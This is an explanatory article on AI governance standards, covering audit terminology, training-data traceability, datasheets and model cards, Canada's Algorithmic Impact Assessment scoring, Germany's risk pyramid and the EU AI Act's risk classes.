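# Standards for AI safety audits, training data traceability and deployment risk classification

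## What the three kinds of standard are and how they get their force

In an AI safety audit, someone other than the developer checks an AI system, or the developer's practices, against stated criteria. Developers train a model, the core of an AI system, by adjusting a very large set of numbers until it performs well on examples, called the training data. Training data traceability is the ability to establish where that data came from, what people did to it and which model was trained on it. Deployment risk classification sorts AI systems or models into classes that determine which duties apply before and during use.

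Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have been writing rules for AI safety audits, training data traceability and deployment risk classification since about 2018. Many of these rules began as voluntary documents, so much of the subject is how such documents become binding.

### What a standard is

A standard is a written, agreed specification of what a product, process or organisation must do. In the usual definition, which the Croatian standards institute HZN publishes, the drafters reach consensus and a recognised body approves the result. World Trade Organization rules define a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory", according to the American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022). If compliance is mandatory, the document is called a technical regulation.

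Standards vary widely in how much they specify. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), separates requirements, which use "shall", from guidelines, which use "should" or "may". Unlike a requirement, a guideline is hard for a company to fail, and NTIA cautioned that guidelines do not amount to a compliance regime.

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes a specification at the precise end of the range. This European Commission specification, for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV, fixes the number of experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople administer the test, which measurements to record and what score counts as a pass. The text of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, contains no such detail. It requires, for instance, that data have "appropriate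 statistical properties", but leaves much of what is appropriate for software that reads X-rays or job applications to be defined in standards.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

The most direct way for a standard to gain force is for a law to cite it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards organisations to draft a text, reviews the result against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard with full legal effect. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the company meets the matching legal requirements and have to prove otherwise if they disagree. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it has to make the whole case for its product itself, which is a strong reason to follow the standard.

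For AI, most of this route was not yet in place in late 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard for the Act, which covers quality management, came out that month after two missed deadlines. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models (those able to do many distinct tasks and be built into many products). It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

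A contract can also make a standard binding, without legislation. If a hospital's purchase agreement requires a supplier to follow a standard, a supplier that departs from it is in breach, even if the law doesn't require the standard. Public purchasers matter most here because they buy so much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strongest requirements for fields such as health and defence.

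Courts can also give a standard force after harm occurs, and insurers can do so beforehand. When someone sues over harm, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, and it can compare the company's conduct with a recognised standard. Brundage and colleagues argue that a company which relied on a credible outside audit could document its care in advance instead of arguing about it afterwards. They are predicting how courts will behave, and they acknowledge that the standard of care for deploying the most advanced AI is unsettled. They make a similar argument about insurers. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because they cannot price them, and audits could supply the data they lack. An insurer that made cover conditional on an audit would in effect make audits mandatory for the companies it covers.

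Finally, buyers can refuse goods that come without a certificate. Under the trade rules, goods that fail a standard can still lawfully be sold, unlike goods that fail a technical regulation, but they may not find buyers. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to become a selling point, especially with governments and regulated industries. They argue that a careless developer can currently make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and that customers have no good way to tell the two apart.

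None of these routes ensures that a standard is good. Many AI standards specify how to measure a risk but not the level at which it becomes unacceptable, partly because their drafters hesitate to settle questions of value. Someone with political authority still has to set that level. NTIA concluded that governments and the public therefore cannot assume that a company that complies with such a standard has managed its risks acceptably.

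### Audits, evaluations and certificates

The vocabulary for checking things against standards is much older than the AI industry. The general term is conformity assessment, which means showing that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the thing being audited meets specified requirements, so those requirements have to exist before the audit starts. Testing is narrower and means determining one or more characteristics by a set procedure.

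Tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do are usually called evaluations. An evaluation might find that a model answers 80 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, but whether that is acceptable depends on a separate criterion. An auditor would consider the result along with whether the developer ran the test properly and acted on the result. Brundage and colleagues add verification, by which they mean confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

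Much depends on who does the checking.

| Who checks | In the case of software that screens job applicants | Name of the resulting statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maker (first party) | The vendor's own staff, or a consultant the vendor hires and controls | Declaration |
| A buyer or user (second party) | An employer thinking of buying the software, or an inspector it sends | No special term |
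| An independent body (third party) | A firm with no stake in the vendor or in using the product | Certification |

The consultant in the top row is an outside firm, but its check is still first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions because it acts on the company's behalf and under its control. Regulators are harder to classify, because ISO/IEC counts those who protect consumers as second parties, while *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives government its own category. ISO/IEC also uses "audit" for internal checks. In AI policy the word more often implies an outsider, and it has that sense here; a company's check on itself is called a self-assessment.

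Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting self-assessment. Developers cannot foresee every way others will use or abuse their systems, and they are judging whether a product is too risky to release while competing to release it. There is some evidence that outside testers help. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. It is harder to know how much such testers miss. They have fewer conflicts of interest than the developer but usually see less, and the developer often has a say in the timing and scope of the tests and in what the testers may publish.

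Accreditation exists because an outside check is only as good as the checker. A certifier attests that a product or company meets the requirements, and an accreditation body attests that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation bodies follow their own international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and may be reviewed by their peers, as ANSI explains on its standards portal. Peer review is the last check in the chain. Accreditation had hardly begun for auditors of the most advanced AI developers in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme. Without agreed standards and recognised auditors, the word "audit" conveys little. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that the word alone does not show how much work the auditor did, its scope, the auditor's qualifications or the degree of confidence.

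### Depths of traceability

Companies and laws use "traceability" for things that differ widely in what they allow an outsider to know.

The shallowest form of traceability is a published description. The developer might report, for example, that it trained the model on public web pages up to a certain date, licensed news archives and conversations with users. Readers learn only what the developer chose to tell them. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found, in a report that Pouget and Zuhdi cite, that the field had no agreed way of describing datasets, so readers may struggle even to compare two descriptions.

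An internal record is more detailed. For each source, the developer records where and when it obtained the data, under what licence, what it filtered out or altered, and which training runs used the result. The developer can then answer specific questions, such as whether a particular model was trained on a particular archive of medical letters, and can find every model affected when a source turns out to be unlawful or corrupt. An auditor with access can pick entries at random and compare them with the stored files, but everyone else has to trust the developer or the auditor.

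The deepest form of traceability is a proof that outsiders can check. One simple component of such a proof is a digital fingerprint, a short string computed from a file that, for practical purposes, always changes if anyone alters a single character. A developer could publish the fingerprint of its dataset before training, and a checker could later recompute it from the files. A match would show that the files are the same, but not that the model trained on those files and nothing else, which is harder to prove and usually what people want to know.

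### What a risk class can rest on

A risk class can be based on what people use a system for. This is the traditional approach in product safety, where manufacturers estimate the severity and likelihood of a harm and plot them on a grid. The EU classifies AI systems largely by use. A system is high-risk, and subject to strict requirements, if it is intended for use in a listed area or a regulated product. This approach is appealing because the same model can do little damage when writing birthday poems but a lot when ranking job applicants. It works poorly for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot list the uses in advance.

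For such models, the class can rest on capability, meaning what the model can do regardless of who uses it. The AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues similarly define "frontier" AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. They prefer capability to computing power or spending because it is more directly related to risk. Under their definition, a model can drop out of the class without changing if its competitors improve. Classifying by capability also requires someone to run the tests, and a poor test can put a model in the wrong class.

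Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, serves as a proxy for the model's capability. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so regulators can know in advance which models to watch. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from fewer operations, and a threshold fixed in law will then fail to cover models as capable as those it once covered.

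### How the three depend on one another: a CV-screening product

Suppose a small company, the vendor, sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. The vendor licenses a general-purpose model from a large developer and adjusts it using past applications and the hiring decisions that followed.

The risk class is decided first, and in the EU it depends on details of the product. Under the guidance on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a main input to their decisions. A tool that only extracts information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt. So one software update that adds a "match score" could move the vendor's tool from exempt to high-risk. An employer can also make a system high-risk by repurposing it to rank applicants. Under the rules summarised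 on the Commission's *Article 25* page, the employer then becomes the system's provider, the party responsible for putting it on the market, and takes on the provider's duties.

The risk class then determines which check the vendor must undergo, which may be less strict than the label "high-risk" suggests. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in most of the listed areas, including employment, assess their own conformity through internal control, without an outside body. These duties apply from 2 December 2027. An employer that wants an independent audit of the vendor, before or after that date, will have to ask for it in the contract.

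Suppose an auditor finds that the software scores women lower than comparable men. The auditor can report the gap but needs a criterion to say whether the product passes. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested, as an illustration, that the Commission could treat a consistent 20 per cent gap between protected groups' scores in job evaluations as grounds for further investigation. The auditor also needs data records to explain the gap. If the vendor kept them, the auditor can examine the past hiring decisions and test whether the gap shrinks when the vendor's adjustments are removed. If it does not, the cause probably lies in the general-purpose model, whose training data the vendor has never seen.

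The audit then depends on what the large developer will share. CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, writes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems, including models, to specify in a written agreement what information and capabilities they will provide. The high-risk classification of the vendor's system thus creates a duty for a company two steps away from the employer. But an agreement to share information does not amount to an audit of the model, and Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model.

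An audit can also show that a system is in the wrong class. A vendor might describe its product as a filing tool, while the auditor finds that it ranks search results by predicted suitability. But if the class determines a vendor's duties and the vendor makes the initial classification, a vendor that wrongly places itself in the exempt class may never be audited. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a customer or a rejected applicant, therefore has to be able to question the class before any audit is due.

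## 2018 to 2021: voluntary documentation and the first risk scores

The first proposals for documenting AI systems, in 2018, relied on developers to describe their own work. Someone who downloaded a dataset to train a model often couldn't find out who had collected it or whom it left out, and the people who knew had no agreed place to record it. Researchers hoped that developers with a good form would supply this information without a regulator requiring it, since users could then compare products and choose the well-documented ones.

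### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, which its creators would write by answering questions about each stage of the dataset's life. The idea came from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

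Suppose a government agency wants to publish 200,000 past benefit applications, with the decision on each, so that others can train models on them. Its datasheet would cover:

- Motivation: why the agency assembled the data, on whose behalf, and who paid.
- Composition: what each record represents, whether the set holds every application or only a sample, and whether it identifies groups, for example by gender or race.
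- Collection: how the agency obtained the data, and whether it came from the applicants themselves or through third parties.
- Preprocessing and labelling: what the agency removed, corrected or filled in.
- Uses: what people have already done with the data, and the tasks for which they should not use it.
- Distribution: how others can get the data and on what terms.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors and issues updates.

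If the agency disclosed in the datasheet that it had left out paper applications, readers would know not to rely on the data for people who apply on paper. But a datasheet has no pass mark and is only a published description, the shallowest form of traceability, so readers have to trust the agency's account.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a matching document for the finished model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of a model card: the model's identity, its intended use, the groups and conditions that could affect its performance (the "factors"), how performance was measured, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice for users. The main addition is performance by group. The developer reports results for each of these groups and conditions, because an overall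 figure can hide differences between them. A model that is right 94 per cent of the time overall might be right 96 per cent of the time for a group that makes up nine tenths of the test cases, and only 76 per cent of the time for everyone else.

Both forms became well known. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each and notes the use of model cards on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. But *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between published model cards and the original proposal, especially on ethics. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a much larger study of about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, found that developers completed the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

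This pattern fits the original theory poorly, because a cautious user needs the limitations and the test results most. It probably arises because developers already have the training details, while finding a model's limitations takes extra work and disclosing them may put users off. An experiment in the same study gave the theory some support. The researchers wrote detailed cards for popular models with little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately. Users seem to reward documentation somewhat, but evidently not enough to make most developers describe their models' weaknesses.

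Researchers are still adapting both forms. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concluded that datasheets needed only a few more questions to document security well. Organisations can also make the forms compulsory for their own staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an organisation refuse to register any training dataset that lacks a datasheet.

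### An audit from inside the company

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) set out a five-stage procedure for checking a system before release. Gebru and Mitchell were also among the paper's nine co-authors. The paper called the procedure an internal audit, though it is a self-assessment by the company's own staff.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and which of the company's stated principles it could breach. They then map the people who built the system and those it will affect, and interview the builders. In the third stage, artifact collection, they gather the documents that the project should have produced, including datasheets and model cards. A missing document can be a finding. Next, the auditors test the system by trying to make it fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity. In the final stage, reflection,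 they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on repairs with the product team. The company decides whether to release the system.

For the benefits model, the auditors might learn from the interviews that the engineers had never seen a paper application, and then test the model on some. An outsider with access only to the finished product would have trouble discovering this. But internal auditors have a conflict of interest, which Raji and colleagues acknowledged, because they share an employer with the people they are checking. The company can also keep the findings to itself or release the system anyway. The framework has remained voluntary, and the first laws to require AI audits, from 2021 onwards, called for independent auditors.

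### Canada turns a questionnaire into a risk class

Some researchers wanted governments to go further with their own systems. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed that public agencies review automated decision systems before acquiring them, disclose them to the public, take comments and allow a period for legal challenges. Canada's federal government launched a tool with the same name in March 2019. It has no comment or challenge period, but its numerical score determines a department's duties.

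Unlike datasheets and model cards, the assessment is compulsory, but only for the federal government. It supports the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which new federal systems have had to follow since April 2020. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.) The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even when software only advises an official who makes the final decision.

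The scoring works as follows in the current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page sets out. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total is the raw impact score, *R*. It also answers 41 questions about mitigation, such as whom it consulted and whether applicants can appeal, worth up to 77 points. This total is the mitigation score, *M*. The current score, *C*, is then:

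- *C* = *R*, if *M* is less than 80 per cent of 77 (that is, 61 points or fewer)
- *C* = 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 80 per cent or more (62 points or more)

Dividing *C* by 169 gives the percentage that determines the level. The table shows the main duties at each level in the directive's 2023 text.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
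| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
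| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

Departments can replace the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At every level they must publish the assessment, test the system for bias, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

### Scoring an invented benefits system

In a hypothetical example, a department plans to use a model to read applications for a disability benefit and recommend approval or refusal, with an officer signing off. The secretariat's page lists the maximum score for each area of risk but not the points for each answer, so the scores below are assumptions.

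| Area | Maximum | Score | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 22 | 14 | Applicants with disabilities; public scrutiny |
| System | 17 | 9 | An outside supplier built it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | Its recommendations are hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | Only one kind of decision, social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 31 | A wrongful refusal harms income and health |
| Data | 55 | 28 | Medical records from several sources |
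| Total | 169 | 92 | |

If the department earns 61 mitigation points, it gets no deduction. Its current score is 92, or 54 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III. A human must make the final decision, and the deputy head must approve the launch.

If the department earns one more mitigation point, for a total of 62, it gets the 15 per cent deduction and its current score falls to 78.2, or 46 per cent. In an older version of the tool, keeping a log of the occasions when staff overrode the system earned one point. The lower score puts the system in Level II, which requires neither the human decision nor the deputy head's approval, although the applicants and the consequences of a wrongful refusal are the same as before. Any raw score from 87 to 99 can drop to Level II in the same way.

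The deduction occurs in practice. Public Services and Procurement Canada reported a raw score of 54 for one of its systems under an older version and a current score of 46, at Level II.

The instructions also require a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. In the invented case, a department unsure about enough of the impact questions could score eight points lower, at 84, just under 50 per cent, without any deduction. Assigning the highest score to unknown answers would give departments a reason to find the answers.

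### How departments have used the score

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how much the score depends on the person answering the questions. The department had a backlog of employment insurance claims to recalculate, with about 300,000 new items a year. It trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or leave unchanged a person's benefit, so that it could close cases where the model predicted no change. The assessment gave the system a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a rating of Level I, which meant it didn't need expert review, notice to claimants or special approval.

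The department reported that the model identified claims with no change 90 per cent of the time. The worst case it named was the model wrongly marking a claim as unchanged when the person was entitled to more money. It nevertheless rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which scored one point. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to justify its ratings for the duration of the effects, for people's rights and for their equality and dignity, although the paragraph doesn't address any of them. Almost every box on the form has something in it, and because the assessment was published, outsiders can at least see how weak some of the answers are.

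A separate entry in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* appears to concern the same tool. In that entry, the system had a raw score of 27, lower than 30, but was still assigned to Level II. The two versions of the questionnaire probably had different maximum scores, so the same raw score could fall in different levels.

Compliance was a problem from the start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that the government had received only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. In the subtitle of *L'évaluation d'impact algorithmique*, a study for the French government's digital directorate, Lehagre (2021) described impact assessment as a tool that had yet to prove itself. The Canadian government has since revised the directive several times. According to the Government of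 Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2023 amendments added measures on explanation, bias testing and expert review, and the June 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* set verifying compliance as a goal and proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming it. The government was still proposing this in the fourth review, which suggests that central checks had been limited. The November 2024 draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also have required an assistant deputy minister's approval at Levels I and II, where the 2023 text required none. It kept the requirements for a human decision and the deputy head's approval at Level III.

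The scheme is still in use, and its questionnaire has grown since 2024, when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. In February 2026 Veterans Affairs Canada published an assessment of a tool that summarises medical and service records for disability claims, although the department's employees make every decision. The government also drew on the published assessments to build a public register of its AI systems in 2025.

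### Germany's five levels

Canada's scheme did not cover private companies. In October 2019, the German government's Data Ethics Commission, a 16-member panel that began work in 2018, proposed risk classes for both public and private systems. Clifford Chance's *Report by the German Data Ethics Commission on data handling* (2019) describes the proposal as a five-tier "criticality pyramid". Criticality here means a system's potential for harm, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be.

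The commission wanted no special rules for the lowest level, where the potential for harm is negligible, and expected most systems to fall there. For the second level, with some potential for harm, it proposed duties such as transparency and a published risk assessment, with checks by authorities after launch. At the third level, for regular or significant potential for harm, authorities could also require approval before launch. The fourth level, for serious potential for harm, added continuous supervision, for instance through a live connection that let the authority monitor the system. Systems at the fifth level, with an unacceptable potential for harm, would be fully or partially banned.

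The commission also distinguished systems by how much of the decision they left to people. A person might use a system's output as one piece of information, have little real room to depart from it, or play no part in the decision. This distinction matters for the Canadian table, where a human decision counts as a safeguard at Levels III and IV, because an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may make the final decision in name only.

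The German levels came with no questionnaire or formula, so legislators and regulators would have had to decide where each kind of system belonged. This avoided the odd effects of a points threshold, but companies couldn't calculate their own class from the report. AlgorithmWatch's *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind* noted that the commission wanted its recommendations applied across the EU, and the idea did reach that level. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had the same broad shape, with no special duties for most systems and a ban on a few, but it relied largely on lists of uses to identify high-risk systems.

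## 2021 to 2024: the European Union writes risk classes into law

Under the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, companies classify their own systems by answering a series of legal questions. The Act has no points total like Canada's, and in most cases no official confirms the classification before launch. The table lists the questions in order.

| Question | Class if yes | Main duties | Check before launch |
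| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the system involve a banned practice? | Prohibited | Do not sell or use it | None |
| Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law? | High-risk | Risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight | Usually a notified body (an officially approved outside assessor) |
| Does it serve a use listed in Annex III, with no exemption? | High-risk | The same | The provider itself, except for some biometric systems |
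| Does it converse with people or generate synthetic content? | Transparency duties, in addition to any high-risk duties | Inform users, mark the content | None |
| None of these | Low-risk | No specific duties | None |

The Act excludes purely military and national security systems, most research and testing before release, and private individuals' personal use. These exclusions appear in the consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's record of the changes the EU adopted in July 2026.

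### Banned practices

The European Commission counts nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, scoring people by their social behaviour, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

Several of the bans have exceptions. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public places only to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can request it up to 24 hours after they start.

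The ninth ban, which takes effect in December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. For providers, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits the ban to systems intended to generate such material and systems without adequate safeguards that foreseeably and reproducibly generate it. An ordinary image generator with effective filters can therefore avoid the ban, so its risk class depends partly on its safeguards.

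### Regulated products

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. AI in a toy or medical device that the manufacturer may certify alone is not high-risk under this rule.

The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of "safety component" in 2026 because the old one risked including systems that posed little danger. AI that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, lift software that shortens waiting times would normally be outside the class, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would be inside it. A product that needs an outside assessment only because it might cause radio interference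 no longer qualifies either.

The legislators also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, they did this to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the machinery regulation. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in that part, which are regulated through their own sector's law instead.

### Listed uses and the exemption

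Software can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The particular use has to be on the list. Scoring exams is listed, but using a chatbot to tell students when the library opens is not. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed, but a ninth area would need new legislation.

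Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system also has to meet at least one of four conditions. For a university that uses AI in admissions, the exemption might cover software that:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
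- improves work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of an offer letter;
- detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, such as an assessor's unusually harsh marks;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating foreign certificates.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. If the university's software used applicants' records to predict who would drop out, it would be high-risk even if staff gave the prediction little weight. This rule may affect fewer systems than it seems to. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, found that they reported little profiling in their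 potentially high-risk systems (EDPS, 2025).

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before launch, register the system and give authorities the document if they ask. The provider therefore has the first say on a question in which it has an interest, but a regulator can later use its written reasoning against it.

The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance with practical examples and issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the draft, involving a human in the decision does not by itself take a system off the high-risk list. The firm adds that the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national regulators to follow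 them. The final version was planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### What a high-risk provider must do

The provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The provider must choose the metrics and thresholds before testing, which makes it harder to adjust the thresholds after seeing the results.

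Providers of high-risk systems also have a traceability duty. Under Article 10, their data practices must cover the data's origin, labelling and cleaning and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Providers must also check the data for biases and gaps. The Act also requires technical documentation, event logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. A postponement in 2026 moved the start of these duties to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products.

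Article 43 determines who checks compliance. In the version that legislators adopted in 2024, which the European Commission reproduces, the rules are as follows:

- For seven of the eight listed areas, providers assess themselves.
- For biometrics, providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's own "common specifications". Otherwise they need a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) takes the notified body's place.
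- For regulated products, the manufacturer follows the product law's usual procedure, with the AI requirements added. If that law allows a manufacturer to skip the outside assessment by following standards, it can do so only if it has also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

The Act's first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026, so biometrics providers probably could not have used self-assessment that year, even if the duties had already applied. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the areas that now rely on self-assessment, but it would have to consider how well self-assessment had worked and whether there were enough notified bodies.

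A provider also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

### Transparency duties and everything else

Transparency duties depend on how the public encounters a system. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that others can detect them. The provider of a recruitment chatbot that ranks candidates has these duties as well as those for high-risk systems.

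For many companies, the Act will mainly mean transparency duties. In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 study of German AI start-ups, 59 per cent of the 111 generative AI firms had transparency duties and 12 per cent had high-risk duties. Systems outside the Act's classes have no specific requirements, but their providers and deployers still have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI.

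### Trying the classes on real systems

While the Act was still in draft, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, tested whether companies could apply the Act's risk classes. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, 2023) used public descriptions of 106 business systems to assess whether each was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, and whether it was banned or high-risk.

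| Result | Systems | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The high-risk share could have ranged from 18 to 58 per cent, depending on how regulators resolved the unclear cases. The Commission had forecast 5 to 15 per cent. Human resources had by far the largest high-risk share, at nine of its ten systems. Marketing and sales was the easiest field to classify, with one unclear system out of 14, while in accounting and finance seven of ten were unclear.

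A few ordinary phrases caused much of the doubt. The law-enforcement entries covered systems used "on behalf of" a public authority, and the testers could not tell whether this included systems used by a company legally required to look for money laundering. They also could not tell when recommending work to an employee became allocating tasks, or whether software that predicts when a machine will fail was a safety component if it was outside the machine.

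The 40 per cent figure may overstate the problem. appliedAI campaigns for European companies' competitiveness, its sample was not representative, and EU officials told it that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower class. The analysis also came before the Article 6(3) exemption, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe acknowledges in its *Risk Classification Database*. That exemption removes some systems from the high-risk class but adds disputable phrases, such as "narrow procedural task". Computer scientists and lawyers classified a different set of German systems in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023). They found that about 30 per cent of the systems would have been regulated, and that it was also often unclear whether a provision applied.

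The appliedAI Institute for Europe based its 2026 study on the final Act. The study covered 628 start-ups with 2,451 AI uses between them. A language model made the first classification, and lawyers reviewed it. The institute could not classify 69 start-ups. Of the other 559, it rated 25.4 per cent high-risk, 26.3 per cent subject to transparency duties and 48.3 per cent low-risk, with none prohibited.

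The institute concluded that the high-risk share was well above the Commission's forecast, but the Commission had estimated a share of applications, while the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use. The start-ups had about four uses each, so if each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, about 6 per cent of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the forecast. The true share is probably higher, but the published result does not show that the forecast was wrong.

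A high-risk classification can be expensive for a small company. According to 2021 research for the Commission, which the institute cites, a company with 50 employees would spend an estimated €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one high-risk product.

### Why general-purpose models did not fit

Classification by use relies on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A large language model has too many possible uses for its developer to specify.

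This left legislators with two poor options. They could treat a model as high-risk because someone might use it to rank job applicants, which would impose strict duties on its harmless uses too. Or they could wait until a company built it into a product for a listed use, and put the duties on that company, which had no control over how the developer trained the model. Some dangers also aren't tied to a particular use. For example, if a model can help someone break into computer networks, every product built on it inherits that ability.

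The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during the negotiations. The chapter classifies models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Providers of all general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

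A model is in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act left the exact tests to later rules but presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold. They add that the notice may be due before training begins, because developers plan their computing power in advance.

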